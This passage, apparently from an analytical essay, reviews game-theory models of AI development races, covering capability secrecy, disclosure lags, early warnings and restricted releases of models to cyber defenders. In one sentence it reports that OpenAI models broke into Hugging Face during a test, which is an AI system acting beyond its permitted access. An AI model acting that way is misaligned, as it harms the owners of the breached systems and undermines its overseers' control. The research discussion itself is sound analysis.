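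If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 60%.

If the teams instead know each other's capabilities, and the rival has 0.6, the rival could reach a score of 0.6 by giving up all precautions. The leader has to match that score, which leaves it a safety level of only 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.4, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2 and would prefer that to losing.

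If the rival turns out to have a capability of only 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.7 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. Publicity helps when the teams are far apart in capability but does harm when they are close.

The table gives the average risk over all possible pairs of teams, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for two teams at full enmity.

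| What the teams know | Nearest real practice | Risk if µ = 1 | Risk if µ = 2 | Risk if µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | Postponed test | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | Secrecy that holds | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | Prompt announcement | 67% | 42% | 23% |

At µ = 1, secrecy makes no difference on average because the good and bad effects of publicity cancel out. Secrecy helps when µ is larger, meaning that skill counts for more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks whenever its rival is close behind.

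Lower enmity can reverse the result and make secrecy riskier. At µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 56% with secrecy and 42% with publicity. The low figures for the postponed test are also misleading as advice, because teams in this model learn nothing about safety from testing. A real lab that skips a test may miss a danger it could have fixed.

Bova and colleagues studied a way to lower the stakes without hiding anything. Firms would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so they would gain less by winning. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, suppose each team finds such a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. A pledge of 62.5% of the prize would then raise the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, the same as under secrecy.

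### When the stronger side can still lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their version, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of chance. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of victory at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case, in which m is infinite.

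When decisiveness is low, cutting precautions gives little advantage, so even states that know they are close mostly stay careful. Secrecy is then more dangerous than publicity, because a weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may take risks in a race it would otherwise give up. When decisiveness is high, a small lead decides the race, and two states that know they are close will sacrifice a lot of safety to get it. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy was riskier than publicity below m = 6 and less risky above it.

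They illustrate both dangers with historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. After the false Navier–Stokes rumour, OpenAI likewise raced to match a result that did not exist.

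Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of harmful publicity, because it revealed a close race and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match them. These cases show the theory is plausible but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each one to illustrate a particular combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

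Nobody has measured m for AI. The threshold of 6 depends on the scale of the simulation, so it can't be applied directly to labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and low decisiveness in new fields. By that reasoning, a race to train a larger version of a familiar model is more decisive than a race to find a new method. OpenAI's forecasters expected a later, quieter GPT-4 launch to reduce acceleration, which fits a decisive race, but they were judging a product launch rather than the disclosure of a test result.

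In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading labs regularly published their results and still spent significantly on safety, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction. They think uncertainty about the path of research explains this. Fear of lawsuits or of losing customers could explain it too. They also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

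In their model, outcomes are worse if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and cuts its precautions further. AI development seems closer to this case than to a race in which only the winner is dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and OpenAI did not need to have won the race for that to happen.

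### Warnings that look like tactics

A lab may also want to disclose evidence of danger and ask everyone to slow down. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

A rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the danger. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. It believes an honest lab would issue a warning in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. After a warning, the rival should raise its estimate to 67%. But if it thinks the lab would issue a warning in half of the harmless cases, to slow its competitors down, the same warning should raise its estimate to only 17%.

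Even an honest warning may fail. A rival that fears losing its place might stop only if it were 80% sure of the danger, so 67% would not be enough. If both labs set such high thresholds, neither starts the safety project, however compelling the warning. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. (Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed.)

A lab that reveals only its most alarming evidence makes this worse, because rivals learn to distrust whatever it shares. They would probably also distrust a lab with a history of hiding results. If it kept a strong model secret last year and now asks for a pause, competitors may reasonably wonder whether it has another one and wants time to use it. Publishing hashes of all its test results, including the reassuring ones, would help the lab prove later that it hadn't selected the evidence afterward, though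 it could still leave out tests it never recorded.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. But a lab that can almost reproduce a result is also a close competitor, and Armstrong and colleagues found that close competitors cut the most corners. Some evidence is easier to check. For example, cryptographers didn't need a model as strong as Mythos to check the attack on HAWK. A claim that a model deceives its developers is much harder to check without access to that model.

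*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even an actual disaster, if limited, would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. A disaster severe enough to make governments hold developers liable could change those stakes.

### Restraint that depends on seeing the rival

In the races described so far, competitors choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if a firm gets ahead of safety research.

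If both firms stay level with safety research, they are pacing. Whether they can keep pacing depends on how often disasters would strike firms that raced (the hazard), how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit (α), and how strongly its rival's capability lowers that profit (β).

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays better than pacing, and the firms race.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, danger alone gives the firms enough reason to pace.
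- Between these limits, each firm will pace if it expects the other to do the same, and race if it doesn't.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival sees a firm's internal progress only after a lag L, when the firm deploys the model. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds up a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival notices. If g is one half and the lag is a year, the cheater gains the equivalent of six months at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

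The disclosure lag matters only when the hazard is between two limits, where the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower limit, pacing won't last however open the firms are, and above the upper limit, they can pace however long the lag is. With illustrative values from the paper (g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3), the limits are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety research, the longest lag the firms can tolerate is about 0.61 units of time for a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary and can't be converted into months, but the example shows that a moderate danger may require much faster disclosure than a severe one, because fear restrains the firms less.

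Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from promising to reveal internal progress early, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside them. Early disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to race will still race, however quickly each sees the other's progress.

In their version with a lag, a hidden AI model earns nothing and harms nobody until the firm deploys it. This leaves out much of what makes internal models worrying. Real companies use them to speed up research, so a secret lead could grow faster than the formula suggests, and an accident could happen before deployment.

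Transparency can also make firms less willing to stop first. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a related model in which this may happen when firms moderately trust each other and can detect a rival's decision quickly. Each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops, so both wait. Very fast detection solves the problem, because neither firm then gains much by waiting.

A more radical option is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. In an illustrative calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found that three racing labs would get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule limiting their research. Immediate publication by all of them would slow the labs to the same pace as the rule, because none could get ahead. Gan's labs would share the findings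 themselves, whereas a lab that announces only a test score gives competitors a target without showing them how to reach it. In this model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which is discouraging for a company that delays alone.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for a different purpose, to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares this policy with public release. In the paper's game, a lab chooses how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers after giving it to defenders. It can also release the model to both sides at once or withhold it from both.

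The defender has more to do than the attacker. It must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by studying a released patch, and write a working exploit.

All the figures in this table are estimates by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Nobody can directly observe how often a model would help someone complete each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from published test results.

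| Step | Weekly chance of success with Claude Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance of success with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a repair | 24% | 31% |
| Test the repair | 29% | 37% |

These rates show why a head start could matter. If both sides have Mythos, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender needs about ten to release a repair. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs nearly twelve weeks, so the defender is slightly faster on average, although the attacker still often finishes first. Users then take about another nine weeks to install the repair, according to an estimate from industry data.

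Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start for Mythos was 24 weeks, which would reduce attacks from 0.34 per week under immediate public release to 0.27. When they varied GPT-5.1's estimates at random, some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. There is also some practical evidence that early access helps. Mozilla reportedly used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

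The 24-week figure is much less certain than the case for a head start, because it depends on what each week of delay costs the lab, which nobody outside the lab knows. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked one at which the best delay was neither zero nor the maximum. They also left out competition between labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 helped a researcher attack HAWK about 14 weeks after the Mythos announcement, so a competitor's model could have given attackers similar help well before the 24 weeks were over.

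This model is about who can use a capability, and it gives no reason to hide that the capability exists.

### How far the results carry over

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong and colleagues) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh) reach different conclusions about secrecy because competitors in the two models use information differently. In the first, a team can use news that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In the second, a firm can also use information about its rival to check that the rival is still holding back. Secrecy may therefore help while labs are racing but do harm once they have agreed to slow down.

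In most of these models, competitors either know about a capability or don't. Real delays are usually brief and only partly effective at keeping the capability secret. A two-week delay can affect safety only if a competitor makes an important decision during it. That is possible, since OpenAI's executives gave staff two weeks to launch a chatbot in November 2022. But a lab plans most of its safety spending over months, so a brief delay would barely affect it.

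Leaks can also leave competitors with false beliefs. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. OpenAI believed a specific false story, and none of these models can predict how much effort such a story will prompt. The models also omit the variables Green and Long recommend, since no capability in them loses its value when a rival learns of it.

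Better data could show which model fits AI best. The table lists what researchers would need to measure.

| Quantity | Secrecy looks safer if | Disclosure looks safer if | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | The lab with the most computing power and skill nearly always gets there first | The order often changes | Which lab first reaches each new score on standard tests |
| Distance between labs | They are close | One is far ahead | Evaluators' comparisons of internal models |
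| Reaction to a rival's news | Labs shorten their safety testing | Testing stays the same | Length of testing before and after a rival's announcement |
| Secret progress during a delay | A lab gains almost nothing | A lab can build a lasting lead | Comparisons of internal and public models |
| Existing restraint | Labs are already racing | Labs have agreed to slow down | Public commitments, checked by evaluators |

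Labs already have most of this information about themselves. Their reaction to a rival's news would be the easiest to study, because companies record when each round of safety testing begins and ends. Google reassigned safety staff after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the effect can be large, but Google was reacting to a successful product. Researchers would need to study cases where a lab announced only a test result separately.
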